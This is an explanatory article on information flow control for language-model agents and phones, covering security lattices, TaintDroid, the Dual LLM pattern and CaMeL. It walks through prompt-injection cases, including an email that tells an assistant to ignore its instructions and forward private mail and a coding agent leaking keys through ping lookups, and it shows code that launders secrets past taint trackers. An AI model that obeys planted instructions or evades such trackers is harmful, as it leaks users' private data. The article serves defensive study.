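# Information flow control and data labels in language-model agents

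## Labels, lattices and the agent loop

Information flow control is a computer security method for controlling where data goes after a program reads it. A system using it attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label attached as programs copy and combine the data, and checks the label before data leaves the system. Researchers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely for military computers. More recently, researchers and software companies have adopted it for language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly query a language model and run the actions specified in its output. Such an agent may be able to read a person's mail, files and calendar and also send messages, so it could leak private data.

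*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails, sent by an attacker, tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the assistant sends a private email to a stranger.

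The example is invented, but attacks like it are common. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists seventeen cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers found the weakness in real products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. In each case, an agent had access to private data, read text that an attacker could influence, and could communicate externally.

### The agent loop

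A language model cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text. To let it act, a developer includes in its input a description of some tools, which are ordinary functions such as reading mail or posting a comment. The model then replies either with an answer for the user or with a tool call, a request in a fixed format that the surrounding program run a particular function with particular arguments. The program decides whether to run it. In the office example the steps go like this:

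1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with descriptions of a tool that reads mail and a tool that sends it.
2. The model replies with a call to the mail-reading tool. The program fetches the emails and appends their text to the conversation.
3. The program sends the model the whole conversation again, which now includes the attacker's sentence.
4. The model replies with a call to the mail-sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient. The program sends the email.

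Without the planted sentence, the call in step 4 would have gone to the manager. The program would have appended the result and queried the model again, and the loop would have ended when the model produced a final answer instead of a tool call. The planner is the part of the agent that decides what the model sees and which action comes next. In the simplest agents, it only appends each new message to the conversation and runs every call the model requests.

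The mail-reading tool is a source, where data enters the agent, and the mail-sending tool is a sink, a tool call through which data can leave. Sinks are easy to overlook. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can carry data to an attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, describes a less obvious sink in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys from a configuration file and pass them to `ping`. Before `ping` contacts a machine, it looks up the machine's name on the network, and that lookup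 delivered the keys to a server the attacker controlled.

Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Both attacks work because trusted instructions and untrusted content are combined in the same text. By step 3, the user's request and the attacker's sentence are part of one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions by their source. A developer can lower the chance of a leak by warning the model to ignore instructions found in emails, but the same model may behave differently from one run to the next, and an attacker can rephrase the planted text indefinitely. Willison scorns products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing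 grade in web security.

### Permission to read and permission to pass on

The leak in the office example comes from combining two permitted actions, reading the mailbox and sending mail. The user's task requires the assistant to do both, so access control, which decides who may open which data and use which functions, correctly approves each one.

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) observed that the access controls of her day governed immediate access to a file or a piece of memory but not where the information could go afterwards. Her model separates the right to access information from the right to disseminate it, and she concluded that a practical system needs controls on both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same distinction for agents. Access control makes a yes-or-no decision about access, and flow control covers what happens to the data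 once access is granted.

The record of attacks on agents supports her view. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) collected eleven real attacks and sorted them by the security principles each one violated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies the same eleven cases by five principles, including least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. Secure information flow is the only one of the five that all eleven attacks violated.

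### From clearances to lattices

The theory began with classified documents. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a report for the MITRE Corporation, modelled a computer as subjects (running programs that act for users) and objects (such as files and data). Each subject and object has a ranked classification and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. Bell and LaPadula defined a compromise as access to information by a subject that lacks either the right clearance or the need to know.

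A limit on reading does not stop a cleared program from copying a secret file into a public one, so the MITRE system, as Denning summarises it, also limited writing. A process may read an object only if the object's class is at or below the process's clearance, and may write to an object only if the object's class is at or above it. Data can move between objects only through a process, so it cannot move to a lower class. Under these rules, the mail assistant would run with a high clearance so that it could read the mailbox, but it could not send anything to an outside address. This would stop the attack, but it would also block a harmless note to a customer, because the rule depends on the clearance of the process, not on what it is sending.

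Denning concluded that any set of labels must have an order and a way to combine them if the rules are to be consistent.

The order is a relation between labels, now usually written ⊑. A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, so B is at least as restrictive as A. The relation must be transitive, because if a program may copy *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, banning a direct copy from *a* to *c* achieves nothing. It must also be reflexive, because leaving data where it is cannot be a violation. If information may flow both from A to B and from B to A, the two labels impose the same restrictions and one is redundant.

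The combining operation is the join, written A ⊔ B. It gives the label for anything derived from data with label A and data with label B, and two conditions fix it:

- A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B. The result is at least as restrictive as each ingredient.
- If A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C. The result is no more restrictive than it has to be.

A finite set of labels with such an order, such a join and a least restrictive label at the bottom forms a lattice. A value computed from data with labels A₁ to Aₙ may go to a place with label B only if A₁ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ ⊑ B. Denning also showed that a sequence of operations is secure if each operation is secure on its own. An enforcement mechanism can therefore check steps one at a time instead of analyzing the whole run.

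The four levels unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret form a lattice in which the join of two levels is the higher one. Denning's richer example uses sets of properties as labels. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, a file that combines medical and financial information may flow only to places whose labels include both properties.

For an agent that works with shared documents, a convenient label is the set of people who may read the data. Costa and colleagues work through a case with two documents. Users A, B and C may read document *x*, and users B, C and D may read document *y*. A summary of both may reveal something from either one, so only people with permission for both should see it:

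{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The join is the intersection. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, so the order runs from large sets to small ones. Before the agent emails the summary, it compares the recipients with {B, C}. An email to B passes. An email to A does not, even though A may read *x*, because the summary also draws on *y*. (Data with several owners, each with their own list of readers, needs a further rule about whose consent a release requires.)

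### Integrity

Confidentiality labels do not protect data from corruption. Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this problem in 1977. One of his examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many programs may read it without harm, but corrupted routes could wreck military logistics in an emergency. No single label can let everyone read the database while preventing nearly everyone from changing it. Biba therefore gave subjects and objects a separate integrity level and reversed the confidentiality rules. A program may read only data at or above its own integrity level and may modify only data at or below it. This prevents unreliable data from flowing into reliable data.

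He also considered a looser version in which a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to the lowest level it has read. A planner follows much the same rule when it treats its model's requests as untrusted after an untrusted web page has entered the conversation.

An integrity label can be the set of people who may have written the data, in which case the join of two labels is their union. If A, B and C can write to *x*, and B, C and D can write to *y*, then any of the four may have contributed to a text that combines *x* and *y*. A larger set is more restrictive because more people could have planted something in the text.

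Costa and colleagues pair the simplest confidentiality labels, public and secret, with the simplest integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. The result is a lattice with four points, in which information may flow upwards along the lines:

```
              untrusted, secret
               /             \
              /               \
     trusted, secret     untrusted, public
              \               /
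               \             /
              trusted, public
```

The user's request starts at the bottom of the lattice, trusted and public. A search in a company database returns trusted, secret data, at the left-hand point, and a public web page is untrusted and public, at the right-hand point. Their join is the top, untrusted and secret. The mail assistant reaches the top as soon as it reads an inbox that strangers can send mail to.

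The secret half of the label prevents the mailbox's contents from being sent to an outsider. On its own, it would still let the attacker choose among the permitted recipients and have a confidential email forwarded to the wrong colleague. The untrusted half prevents this because the planner won't run any call with consequences while the planted email is in the conversation.

### Noninterference

Purdue University's lecture slides *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* criticize the Bell-LaPadula model because its rules about reading and writing describe controls that prevent illegal flows without defining "no illegal flow". Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied a definition, which they called noninterference. SRI, the research institute where computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one security domain is noninterfering with another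 if nothing done in the first can influence what is later visible to the second.

For a deterministic system with public and secret inputs, the condition is short. Let out(*p*, *s*) be everything an outside observer sees when the public input is *p* and the secret input is *s*. Then for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂:

out(*p*, *s*₁) = out(*p*, *s*₂)

For the assistant, this means that if it runs twice with the same request but different mailboxes, an outsider must see exactly the same behaviour both times. That guarantee is too strong for most assistants. Costa and colleagues judge that enforcing it would come close to banning every call with publicly visible effects after any call that may have read secret data. They settle for a weaker property, which relies on a distinction that also comes from Denning.

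### Explicit and implicit flows

An explicit flow copies or transforms data into an output:

```
text = read_mail()
post_comment(text)
```

An implicit flow reveals something through which action the program takes:

```
if "merger" in read_mail():
    post_comment("Good morning")
```

The comment contains nothing from the mailbox, so it could be labeled public. But anyone who knows the program learns from the comment that the mail mentions a merger, and they also learn something if no comment appears. Denning stressed that information flows from the condition to the output whether or not the conditional statement runs.

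That makes implicit flows hard to catch with taint tracking, which carries labels from inputs to results while a program runs. Denning gives a small program, which she credits to J. S. Fenton, that defeats a plausible tracker. In the program, *a* is a secret true-or-false value, and *b* and *c* start out public.

```
b = false; c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

Suppose that whenever an assignment runs inside an `if`, the tracker adds the condition's label to the variable's label. If *a* is false, the second line sets *c* to true, and the tracker marks *c* secret. The test in the third line then fails, so *b* stays false and public. If *a* is true, the second line does nothing, so *c* stays false and public. The third line then sets *b* to true, and *b* stays public because *c* is public. In both cases, *b* ends up equal to *a*, with a public label.

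The tracker went wrong because it updated labels only on statements that ran. Denning fixed this by having the compiler analyse the program beforehand, find every variable that a branch could change, and insert instructions to raise those variables' labels even when the branch is skipped. This requires the text of both branches.

Many later systems, including the one by Costa and colleagues, track explicit flows and accept that some information leaks through the choice of actions. This is a reasonable tradeoff for the office attack, because copying out an email is an explicit flow, and leaking one yes-or-no signal per tool call is far slower. But an attacker who needs only one bit, such as whether a merger is coming, can still get it through the choice of actions.

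### Exceptions and label creep

Labels that only ever become stricter would prevent much legitimate work, so flow control systems provide exceptions. Declassification is an authorised loosening of a confidentiality label. When the user reads the project summary and approves sending it to a customer who is not on the list of readers, she declassifies it. Endorsement is an authorised raising of data's trust level. An administrator might endorse an outside service's documentation for use by a coding agent that may need to follow the instructions in it.

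Deciding who may grant such exceptions, and on what evidence, is an old and unsolved problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a digital signature on documentation could justify a more lenient label, but cautions that a signature proves only where a text came from, not that it is correct or safe. A declassification also gives little protection if the attacker can trigger it. One remedy, robust declassification, allows a release only when no untrusted data has influenced the decision.

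Exceptions matter because of label creep, in which restrictive labels build up until the system blocks almost everything. This happens because the join of several labels is always at least as restrictive as each of them. Denning describes an early design, Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, in which each process carried the join of the labels of everything it had read, and that label could never become less restrictive. An agent's context label behaves the same way, because it is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in a run.

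Say an assistant works for A. It reads a team calendar with readers {A, B, C}, then a salary note with readers {A, B}, then a letter that only A may read. The context label is now {A}. A asks the assistant to tell B when the team meets. B can see the time in the calendar, but the check blocks the message because it comes from a context labeled {A}.

Biba ran into the equivalent with his sinking integrity levels. A program could lock itself out of data it needed merely by reading the wrong file, and nothing short of restarting the program would restore its access. He thought this made ordinary programming awkward at best. For an agent a restart means a fresh conversation, which also discards whatever the agent had found out. The other way round creep is to declassify, and people who have to approve exceptions all day tend to stop reading them. Between work that stalls and approvals that mean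 little, strict flow control had limited appeal outside settings such as the military, where a leak costs more than an inconvenience. (For agents, researchers have measured the cost in unfinished tasks and in requests for approval.)

### Why language models make tracking harder

In conventional software, more precise tracking handles at least part of this problem well. Denning and Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, showed how a compiler can check a program's flows before it runs. For a statement such as `d = a + b * c`, the compiler looks up the labels of *a*, *b* and *c*, takes their join and verifies that the result may flow to *d*. If another line computes *e* from public values only, *e* remains public, even though the program handled secrets earlier. The compiler can make these checks because the program's text shows which inputs can affect which outputs.

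A language model has no such lines to follow. The planner gives it the user's request, the calendar, the salary note and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence may affect any part of the reply. If the assistant has read forty private emails and a public bus timetable, and the user asks when the next bus leaves, the answer very probably depends on the timetable alone, but nobody can establish that by inspecting the model's computation the way a compiler inspects an assignment. The planner also cannot rely on the model's own account of what it used, because a planted instruction could have told the model to encode information from the emails in its choice of words.

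Implicit flows also become harder to track. When a model requests one tool and not another, it has in effect taken a branch, and the condition may involve everything in the conversation. Denning's compiler could examine the branch a program did not take because that branch was in the code, but a model's alternatives are not written out.

Costa and colleagues therefore label each reply with the join of the labels of everything in the model's input, and acknowledge that this may be stricter than necessary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise concludes that, with current techniques, the only safe assumption when data from several sources enters a model together is that all of it may have reached the output. Under this rule, the first private email the model reads raises the label of the whole conversation, so even the departure time of the bus is treated as confidential.

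## TaintDroid: tracking private data to the network on a phone

In 2010, smartphone users faced much the same problem as the owner of a mail assistant. Android, Google's operating system for phones, asked users to approve an app's access to their location and to the internet. They could not then tell whether the app sent their location to a weather service, to its developer or to an advertiser. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) describes a modified version of Android that tracks private data through apps as they run and records when they send any of it over the network.

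### Tags on variables, messages and files

Enck and colleagues call their labels tags. A tag is a set of markings such as "location" or "phone number", stored as 32 bits beside every variable, with one bit for each kind of private data the system can distinguish. The join of two tags is their union, so text built from a location and a phone number carries both markings.

TaintDroid assigns tags at the interfaces through which apps obtain private data. It doesn't need to examine the content, because everything from the GPS hardware is location data and everything in the address book is contact data. The researchers added code to Android's location manager, the address book, the camera and microphone, and the functions that return the phone number, the SIM card's serial number and the IMEI, a number that identifies the handset. Apps have no function for removing a tag, because an untrusted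 app could use one to hide a leak.

Inside an app, tags follow variables. Android ran each app in an interpreter, a program that carries out the app's instructions one at a time, and the researchers changed the interpreter so that each instruction also updates the tags:

- `a = b` copies *b*'s tag to *a*.
- `a = b + c` gives *a* the union of the tags of *b* and *c*.
- `a = 5` clears *a*'s tag, because a constant reveals nothing private.

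TaintDroid keeps one tag for each array to save memory. If an app stores a private number in an array of harmless ones, TaintDroid treats anything the app later reads from that array as private.

Apps also exchange data in messages. Each message has one tag, the union of the tags of everything in it, and the receiving app's interpreter puts that tag on every value it reads out. Separate tags for each value would be more precise, but a malicious receiver could drop some of them by unpacking a series of numbers as text. Each file also has one tag, which passes to whatever an app reads from it.

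Some of Android's own functions are machine code, so the interpreter cannot track data through them. For many of these functions, TaintDroid labels the result with all the tags on the inputs. It blocks apps from loading their own machine code, which about 5% of popular free apps included in mid-2010.

The final check is in the system library that hands data to the network. If the data has a tag, TaintDroid logs the tag, the app and the destination. It does not stop the transmission.

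### From the GPS sensor to an advertiser

Several apps in the researchers' tests sent the user's location to AdMob, an advertising network. The data travels like this:

1. The location manager obtains a GPS reading, and the added code tags the latitude and longitude as location.
2. The location manager sends the reading to the app in a message, which carries the location tag.
3. The app's interpreter unpacks the message and tags both numbers.
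4. Advertising code inside the app writes the numbers into a web request. The text of the request now has the tag too.
5. The app passes the request to the network library, which finds the tag and logs the transmission to admob.com.

One such request contained the coordinates in plain text, beginning 47.66 and -122.31, beside an identifier for the app's publisher. Anyone inspecting the phone's traffic could have spotted these coordinates, but four apps sent location to another company, Flurry, in a binary format that a search for coordinates would miss. TaintDroid flagged these transmissions too, because a tag stays on data when an app changes its format. The researchers could not read the binary messages directly, so they inferred from the sequence of events that the messages contained location. Flurry's code registered for location updates, the app received a tagged message from the location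 manager, and the app then reported that it was sending data to Flurry's server.

### Thirty apps and what they sent

To see how common this was, Enck and colleagues started with the 50 most popular free apps in each category of Google's app store, 1,100 in total. Of these, 358 asked for internet access along with access to location, the camera or audio, and the researchers picked 30 of them at random. They used each app by hand, for just over 100 minutes altogether, and checked TaintDroid's log against a recording of the phone's network traffic.

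The apps made 1,130 connections, of which TaintDroid flagged 105. The researchers judged 37 of those clearly legitimate because they came from Google Maps, which needs a location to fetch the right map. They counted the other 68, from 20 apps, as potential misuse. Fifteen apps sent location to advertising servers, in some cases without displaying an advertisement. Only two of the fifteen showed a licence agreement, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Seven apps sent the IMEI to their own servers without disclosing it. Two sent the phone number and SIM card identifiers, and one of these apps did so right after installation, before the user had opened it, and again every time the phone started.

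Thirty apps is a small sample, and the test covered only the features the researchers happened to use. They found no false alarms among the flagged connections, apart from one data source discussed below. They could not tell how many leaks TaintDroid had missed, because they did not have the apps' source code.

The study also depended on human judgement about which flows were acceptable. The researchers could tell from the tags that location data had left the phone and where it had gone. They looked at server names, consent screens and what the app was doing at the time to decide whether the user had agreed to it. Blocking every tagged connection would have kept the data from advertisers, but it would also have broken the maps that needed it.

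Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) tested the apps again two years later, in September 2012, and reported the results in *TaintDroid*, an extended version of the paper. Twenty of the thirty apps were still available, and eighteen of those ran on the modified phone. About the same share as in the first test handled private data suspiciously. Of the fifteen apps that had sent location to advertising or analytics servers, eight remained in the store, and three of those still sent it.

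### What tracking cost

Tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 14% and used 4.4% more memory. Messages between apps took 27% longer, and photos took about half a second longer to capture, partly because the system had to tag the file. The researchers noticed almost no delay in ordinary use, since apps spend most of their time waiting. Earlier systems that tracked every machine instruction ran 2 to 20 times slower, on top of the slowdown from emulating a whole computer.

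The 14% figure was measured on an earlier, slower version of Android. Later versions translated frequently used code into machine code while an app ran. On those versions, Enck and colleagues measured an overhead of 32%, or 18% with the translation switched off. Translation made ordinary code run faster, so handling tags took up a larger share of the running time.

The researchers had to disable one data source, the IMSI, which is a number that identifies a mobile subscriber. It begins with country and network codes that Android uses as settings in many of its internal messages. When the IMSI was tagged, every message containing those codes was marked private in full, and the tag spread from there to unrelated data. This label creep occurred even though TaintDroid could track variables separately.

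### Copying a secret without its tag

TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows. To catch implicit ones, it would have to analyse the branches an app did not take, as Denning's compiler did with a program's source code. Enck and colleagues did not have the source code of other companies' apps, and the form in which Android stored apps did not record where each branch ended. Recovering that information on the phone would have slowed it down and produced false alarms. The researchers accepted that a truly malicious app could evade the tracker. (Costa and colleagues later gave the corresponding guarantee for agents a formal definition, called explicit secrecy.)

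Evading it takes very little code. Suppose `digit` is one digit of the user's phone number, and TaintDroid has tagged it.

```
copy = 0
while copy != digit:
    copy = copy + 1
send(copy)
```

The variable `copy` starts as a constant, and each pass through the loop adds another constant, so it never gets a tag. The private digit determines only how many times the loop runs, and TaintDroid does not carry a tag from a comparison to the instructions that depend on it. The loop ends when `copy` equals `digit`, and the app then sends `copy` without a tag. The app can send the whole number by repeating this for each digit.

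*Android Implicit Information Flow Demystified*, a 2015 conference paper by You, Liang and colleagues, reports a search for every way to do this on Android. The researchers found 54 instructions that choose the program's next step according to a value, including some that do so by triggering an error. They wrote nine short programs based on these instructions and inserted each into a real app that leaked the phone number. All nine evaded TaintDroid, and each copied the number in less than a tenth of a second. The slowest could copy 1M of random data in just over a second.

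A loop inside an app leaks data at processor speed, far faster than an agent that leaks one signal per tool call, but the two can otherwise look alike. One of the nine programs uses the secret digit to select a button on the screen, and code attached to that button records the matching digit.

In a public collection of malicious Android apps, You and colleagues also found the technique in two samples, DroidKungFu3 and AnserverBot, which used branches to encode a SIM card number and an IMEI before sending them. They note that this may have been inadvertent. Their remedy adds a tag only where a branch closely ties the new value to the secret. They report that it caught all nine programs and both malware samples with an acceptable slowdown, but say that complete tracking of such flows is generally intractable.

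Tagging everything that depends on a private branch marks too much data as private. Cox, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) tested this in *SpanDex* with a version of TaintDroid that also tracked branches, though only along the paths an app took. They entered passwords into the official apps for LinkedIn, Twitter, Tumblr and Instagram. Ordinary TaintDroid flagged only login messages, which did contain the password. The extended version also flagged many other network transmissions and file writes, in which the researchers could find no trace of a password. When an app checks that a password is long enough, the result reveals almost nothing about the password, but a tag with one bit per secret cannot record how much is revealed.

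SpanDex, their alternative, estimates how much an app's branches have revealed about the password and ignores the flow while the amount is small. It limits what apps may do with a password, and 42 of 50 popular apps ran normally under it. Using a list of leaked passwords, the researchers predicted that for 90% of users, an attacker would need more than 80 login attempts to guess the password. The approach works because passwords have a known form and apps use them in a few predictable ways, neither of which is true of emails.

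Tools that inspect an app before it runs can examine both sides of a branch. *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows* (2013), an announcement from one such tool's developers, gives the example of an app that sends the word "hello" 123 times in place of the secret number 123. FlowDroid flags this implicit flow because sending the message depends on the number. *ARTist* (2016) describes a tracker that works while an app runs. The tracker is built into Android's compiler and has access to each app's full code, but the paper leaves implicit flows to future work.

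### Labels on whole processes

A few years before TaintDroid, the research operating systems Asbestos, HiStar and Flume tracked data more coarsely. As Cox and colleagues describe them, these systems put one label on all of a process's memory and one on each file or network connection, and update the labels when the process asks the operating system to move data. A clever loop does not help an attacker, because once a process has read a secret, the system treats everything it then sends as secret. That includes harmless messages, so developers had to supply declassifiers, trusted programs between a process and the outside that may remove labels. Cox and colleagues say declassifiers are hard to write because they have little information about the context in which the data arose, and that existing apps need changes to work with them.

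### What agents can reuse

TaintDroid's method of labelling data at the source carries over well to agents. A tool that reads mail is as clear an interface as a phone's location manager, and a developer can label everything it returns without examining each email. Checking at the sink carries over too, although an agent's policy engine has to decide before the tool call runs, whereas TaintDroid could leave the decision to a person reading a log. TaintDroid loses track of data once it leaves the phone, even if the same data comes back in a server's reply. An agent that saves a private note to an outside service and reads it back later has the same problem, unless the service returns the label with the note.

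TaintDroid could track data between source and sink because the interpreter had a rule for every instruction, and each rule specified which inputs determined the result. A language model has no such rules, so this part of the method fails when data passes through the model.

The closest match in TaintDroid to a language model is machine code it could not track, where the result gets the tags of all the inputs. This rule is exactly right for a function that computes a cosine from one number. Costa and colleagues apply what amounts to the same rule to each reply from a language model, where it is cautious. The coarse rule worked for TaintDroid because apps processed much of their private data in code the interpreter could track. In a simple agent, the model does nearly all of that processing, so the agent ends up with one label for everything, much like a process in HiStar.

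## The Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL: separating planning from untrusted data

Developers can keep an agent from ending up with a single label by using two models, so that the model choosing the actions never reads untrusted data. Willison (April 2023) proposed such a split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted to know what kind of assistant a developer could responsibly build if nobody ever found a way to make models ignore planted instructions.

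### Two models and a controller

Willison's design has three parts:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. It reads only trusted input, which mostly means what the user typed.
- The quarantined model processes emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written. It has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may start following an attacker's instructions at any moment.
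- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools, passes text to the models and displays results to the user.

The controller must never show the privileged model what the quarantined model wrote, because a planted instruction can make the quarantined model repeat it. The controller stores the text in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. Willison's example is a user who asks for a summary of her latest email:

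1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email and names a variable, `$VAR1`, to hold it.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it in `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
4. The controller stores the summary in `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model that the summary is finished.
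5. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` after a short introduction. The controller fills in the summary and shows it to the user.

| | Privileged model | Quarantined model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | reads it | doesn't receive it | passes it on |
| Text of the email | doesn't receive it | reads it | stores it |
| Summary | doesn't receive it | writes it | stores and displays it |
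| Names `$VAR1` and `$VAR2` | uses them | doesn't receive them | replaces them with text |

If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tool for forwarding anything. The privileged model's context label stays trusted and public no matter how many emails the assistant processes.

Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. This keeps planted sentences out, although the answer may still reveal something private.

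Willison called the Dual LLM pattern, his own solution, "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single feature that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also target the user through the summary she reads. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model encode her private data as a block of text and tell her to paste it into a website to get a funny picture. The controller also has to restrict links and images in the summary. Willison did not expect approval prompts to stop such attacks, because he thought people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

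### Letting the planner read trusted results

Some tasks are hard to plan without seeing any results. For example, a planner needs to know the amounts when a user asks an assistant to read the emails about company budgets and notify her manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) used integrity labels to decide which results a planner may read.

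In the f-secure system, a planner model produces one step at a time in a fixed format. An executor, written in ordinary code, carries out the step. It can handle any data and can pass it to another model. A security monitor stores the result with its label and gives the planner a reference to it. When the planner tries to load the result, the monitor supplies the content only if the label marks it as trusted.

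In the budget example, the search returns three emails. Two come from colleagues and give budgets of $724 and $1,024. The third comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. The user's settings mark colleagues as trusted, and the monitor checks each email separately, so the planner receives the two budgets but not the attacker's message. The planner finds that $1,024 is over the limit and requests the notification.

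Combined data takes the join of its sources' labels, so when the executor appends an untrusted file of medical studies to a trusted file of clinical notes, the monitor labels the merged file untrusted. The planner can still have the merged file sent to a doctor by using a reference to it, without reading the contents.

Wu and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for this design. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted and may differ in everything else. Then for every request *q* and every sequence of steps *π*:

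Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₂]

The condition compares probabilities because a model may respond differently to the same prompt. If the condition holds, an attacker who controls only untrusted data cannot change the probability of any sequence of steps.

The researchers also tested f-secure against a set of planted instructions, using four models. An ordinary agent built on GPT-4 Turbo followed 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of the strengthened ones, while f-secure followed none with any model. But the researchers marked every tool result untrusted for this test, so f-secure's design guaranteed that result by keeping the planner from reading any planted instruction. The test is little evidence of how f-secure performs when some senders are trusted. If a trusted colleague forwards an attacker's text in good faith, the planner will read it.

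### A correct plan with the wrong address

f-secure has only integrity labels, and it uses them only to protect the planner. Nothing checks where private data goes once the planner has chosen a step. Dual LLM has the same gap, as researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credited them with finding a flaw he had not known about.

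In the CaMeL paper's example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Without reading the notes, the privileged model can plan to find them, extract the name and address, fetch the document, and send it. Nothing written in the notes can change these steps. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so anyone who can edit the notes can plant an instruction to return a different address. The controller then makes the planned call and sends the document to the attacker.

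The attacker may not need to plant an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists false data as a separate kind of attack from planted instructions. In one example, an attacker supplies a value that an agent uses in a payment. A false address for Bob in the notes would work the same way, even against a model that ignored every planted instruction.

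### How CaMeL runs a request

The DeepMind paper's answer is a system named CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models, but labels every value and checks every tool call. Willison and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted version of Python. The DeepMind researchers chose Python because models write it well.
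2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program and records which variables it computed from which others.
3. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each value. In CaMeL, these are tags that record the value's sources and who may read it.
4. When the program needs a fact from a piece of text, it calls the quarantined model as a function and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer as a tagged variable.
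5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

CaMeL can track data much as TaintDroid did, because the privileged model writes a program for the interpreter to run. An answer from the quarantined model still needs the join of its inputs' labels, but each call receives only the text the program passes to it. This helps with label creep. The assistant described earlier could not tell B when the team meets because it had also read a private letter. In a CaMeL program, the calendar and the letter would be separate variables. The meeting time would come from the calendar alone, so B could still receive it.

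Willison illustrates the checks with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. This is a condensed version of his program:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="Don't forget we meet tomorrow")
```

The policy for `get_last_email` always allows the call. The interpreter stores the result in `email` and records where it came from. A stranger could have written the email, so the value is untrusted.

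On the next line, the quarantined model reads the email and looks for Bob's address. The required type prevents it from returning a planted sentence, but it could still return an attacker's address, which is also a valid email address. The interpreter records that `address` derives from `email`, so `address` is untrusted too.

In the final call, the subject and body are trusted because the privileged model wrote them as constants, but the recipient is untrusted. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter sends the message immediately only if the address is already trusted under the user's rules. Otherwise, the system can ask her to approve it. Either way, trust in the address has to come from something other than the email, which amounts to endorsing the address.

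The reminder reveals little, but Bob's document may be confidential, so its list of permitted readers matters. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a policy that blocks an email when the recipient may not read the attached document, even if the quarantined model supplied the address. If only the user and Bob may read the document, the attacker's address fails the check. The attacker could still change the document's name in the notes, and the policy would let the wrong document go to Bob if he is allowed to read it.

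CaMeL also helps protect privacy. The privileged model does not receive the results of tool calls, so the company hosting it does not see them either. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine.

### Leaks through the interpreter

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that did not rely on adding more AI. It came without a formal proof, though, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified two ways for information to leak through its tracking.

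CaMeL handles a simple implicit flow. If a program sends a fixed message only when a bank balance is above some threshold, the interpreter treats the call as dependent on the balance and blocks it. But if the branch only changes a variable, the interpreter raises that variable's label only when the branch runs. Fenton's program exploits this mistake, and Garby and colleagues adapted his program to record whether the balance is above the threshold in a variable that stays public.

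The other leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failed run. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, and nothing tracks that signal. Each signal reveals only one bit, but a program that can keep retrying could extract the whole secret bit by bit.

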